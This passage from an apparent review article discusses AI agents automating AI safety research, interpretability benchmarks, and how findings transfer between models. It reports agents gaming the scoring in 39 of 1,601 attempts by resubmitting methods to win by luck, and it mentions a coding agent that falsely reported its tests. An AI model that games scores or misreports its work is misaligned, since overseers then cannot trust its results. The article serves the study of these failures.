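The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's ability in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. They also barred the agents from using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.

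The best methods closed 26% of the gap for flattery, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, and a human researcher who relies on one proxy task runs the same risk.

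For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea both passed the ability checks and improved the score. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

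Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. Still, five agents at $4 an hour each cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, so they may not need experienced researchers to suggest methods. But people had already decided which behaviours mattered, chosen the benchmarks and written the rules. The rules were necessary because 39 of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by luck. None of the 39 became a reported result.

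In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best set of about 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The result covers only those ten behaviours, so it doesn't show that the two versions are about equally safe overall.

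The study leaves out most of what makes interpretability difficult. Its methods apply to problems that someone can already measure, and Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would be slow. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

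The agents did find a use for interpretability in preventing jailbreaks. They combined ordinary safety training with edits to the refusal direction, which interpretability researchers had described in 2024. If agents can try new combinations of published findings with little effort, a finding may become useful even if its discoverer never works out an application.

### What should people leave to the agents?

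Automation could make it sensible to postpone slow work. Suppose a foundational project would take people ten years, but in three years AI agents will be able to do it in one. A team that waits will finish after four years, which could meet a deadline the project would otherwise miss, and the team could spend the first three years on something else.

Relying on AI agents works only if someone can tell whether their answers are right. Agents may first take over tasks with clear scores, which would make human judgement the scarce part of research. Once a researcher has written a good proxy task, agents can search for methods that solve it, but she would still have to choose the North Star and notice when the task stops tracking it.

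Kalupahana (2026), in *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, ranks ten fields by how easily people can check the results (feedback) and how much AI companies would gain from automating the work (incentive). Mechanistic interpretability ranks second, with five out of five for feedback and four for incentive. Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check, ranks first. Agent foundations ranks last, with one point for each.

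Kalupahana calls the ranking rough and hand-wavy, and the score of five for feedback seems too generous. That score fits steering, where a researcher can see whether the outputs change, but most explanations can't be checked against a known correct answer. Kalupahana also expects new methods to need some human insight. One commenter thought that the hardest parts of alignment to automate are also the most important. Another expected all the fields to be automated at about the same time, since models lack a general ability to explore, not technical knowledge. If so, the ranking is a poor reason to choose one field over another.

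A researcher who expects automation can choose projects that will make the agents' work easier to check. For the false test report, she could collect several hundred real sessions and establish by experiment why the agent misreported its tests in each. This would take much careful work, but later investigators, human or AI, could check their methods against the collection. Nanda's team also lists teaching agents to do interpretability among its robustly useful settings.

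### How good are agents at interpretability?

Agents can already do some of the routine work. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), agents proposed competing explanations of a model's components and repeatedly tested them with new prompts. Their explanations were better than labels that a model wrote in a single attempt.

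*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a harder search task. An agent receives a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and has to find the component that best represents it among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agent writes its own test texts, checks which components they activate and submits one component. The paper compares ten agents on 20 concepts, using components that human experts had selected as reference answers.

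| Measure (higher is better) | Best agent | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Activates on the concept but not on similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Activates strongly compared with other components | 75.4 | 100 |
| Steers the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of the three | 65.8 | 85.6 |

A different agent scored best on each of the three measures, and Kimi K3 had the best average. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding components that distinguish a concept, but much worse at finding ones that influence what the model writes. AxBench found a similar gap between detecting a concept and steering with it.

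The agents' mistakes were often misinterpretations of their test results. In one case, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The component it chose was stronger on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), which showed that it was the wrong component, but Opus submitted it anyway. On another task, Opus tested a candidate for the concept "cat" on the phrases "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The component was active on both, so Opus correctly rejected it for detecting the letters rather than the concept.

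Agents that rank higher on a general index of AI ability also tended to do better on this benchmark, so the gap may shrink as models improve. But the agent starts with a given concept and has to find one component, so it could do this perfectly and still be unable to decide which concept is worth looking for.

### Training an assistant to interpret

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt proposes automating more than the search by training an AI assistant solely to understand another model. Researchers would first choose a task that requires knowing something about the model's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention. They would then train the assistant on a huge number of examples and build it so that people can read what it has learned.

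His group's predictive concept decoder is an example. An encoder receives the model's activations and reduces them to a short list of concepts. A decoder, which sees only this list, then answers questions about the model. If *a* is the activation, *q* the question and *y* the correct answer, training tries to maximise

*log p(y | q, E(a))*,

where the encoder's output *E(a)* contains only 16 active concepts. The decoder can't use information that the encoder left out, so people can check which concepts an answer depended on.

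Steinhardt presents this as an alternative to both sides of the December 2025 dispute. He thinks that pragmatic researchers underestimate how much networks build complex computations from simpler ones, and that the ambitious approach is indirect and may be impossible. His assistant would have an incentive to understand the whole model, but people would judge it by answers they can often check. It should also improve with more data and computing power, without needing a new method.

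This last point is the main attraction for someone with a deadline. A researcher would design the training task and make the answers useful to people, and the assistant would do the rest. However, an assistant can learn to answer its training questions well without being much help on new ones. In an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, two similar tools, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for explaining unplanned behaviour.

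Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, raises the related objection that an assistant trained to predict accurately might produce explanations that sound right but don't help anyone catch a mistake. He proposes a system in which, for example, a doctor asks why a model suggested a diagnosis, spots a false assumption in the explanation and requests a correction. An agent would then choose a method, change the model permanently and check for side effects. An explanation would count as good if it let the doctor notice the error. The proposal has no results so far, and each judgement requires an expert's time, so collecting as many judgements as Steinhardt's approach collects training examples would be hard.

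### Do findings transfer to other models?

A project that finishes before more powerful AI arrives can still be useless if its findings apply only to the model the researcher studied. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether findings carry over between models, on 11 open models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters each. The researchers found a direction in one model, converted it for use in another and measured how well it worked there.

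To convert a direction, they ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. They then compared the converted direction with one built in the second model from scratch:

*recovery = (effect of converted direction − no intervention) / (effect of native direction − no intervention)*.

Suppose the native refusal direction makes a model refuse 80% of harmless requests, up from zero, and the converted one makes it refuse 60%. The recovery is then 75%.

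With a map fitted on ordinary questions, refusal directions recovered an average of 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised this to 102%, while random directions recovered at most about 1%. A map fitted only on school maths problems recovered 2%. The map can convert a direction only if its training prompts vary along that direction, and maths problems don't differ much in how harmful they are.

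This is good evidence that different models represent refusal in corresponding ways, but converting the direction saves a researcher little work. Armstrong and colleagues used the same 32 prompts to build the refusal direction in the second model from scratch, and that direction recovered 97%. Conversion was more useful for a direction that identifies correct answers to science questions, where it replaced about 25 labelled examples.

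Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, are less optimistic about explanations of reasoning. They used a standard similarity measure to compare models' activations, where 1 means that two sets of activations have the same structure. The score was 0.875 in the layers before a model settles on its answer and 0.274 in the layers after. They conclude that findings about how models process their input, such as induction heads, should generalise, but findings about reasoning in the late layers probably won't.

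That prediction is based on similarity scores, not on a test of whether particular explanations transfer. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction for correct answers worked well in other models even three-quarters of the way through the layers, but they used it only to read activations, never to steer. Usama and Chang report that models can share information about correctness that has no effect on their answers, so the two results are compatible. A detector may transfer even when an explanation of how the model reaches its answer doesn't.

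Neither study compares successive generations of the most advanced models, and Armstrong and colleagues didn't test SAE components or circuits. The closest comparison is Anthropic's steering against evaluation awareness, which had much less effect on Opus 4.6 than on Sonnet 4.5. That result is ambiguous, because the newer model may have had less misbehaviour to reveal. Gao's claim that deep understanding carries over better than techniques do therefore remains largely untested.

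A researcher can still prepare for the next model by keeping the materials she used to build her tool. If she has a probe that detects a coding agent's false test reports, the labelled transcripts and the code will probably stay useful longer than the probe. When a new agent comes out, she can record its activations on the same transcripts, train a new probe in a day or so, and test it on the new agent's own reports.
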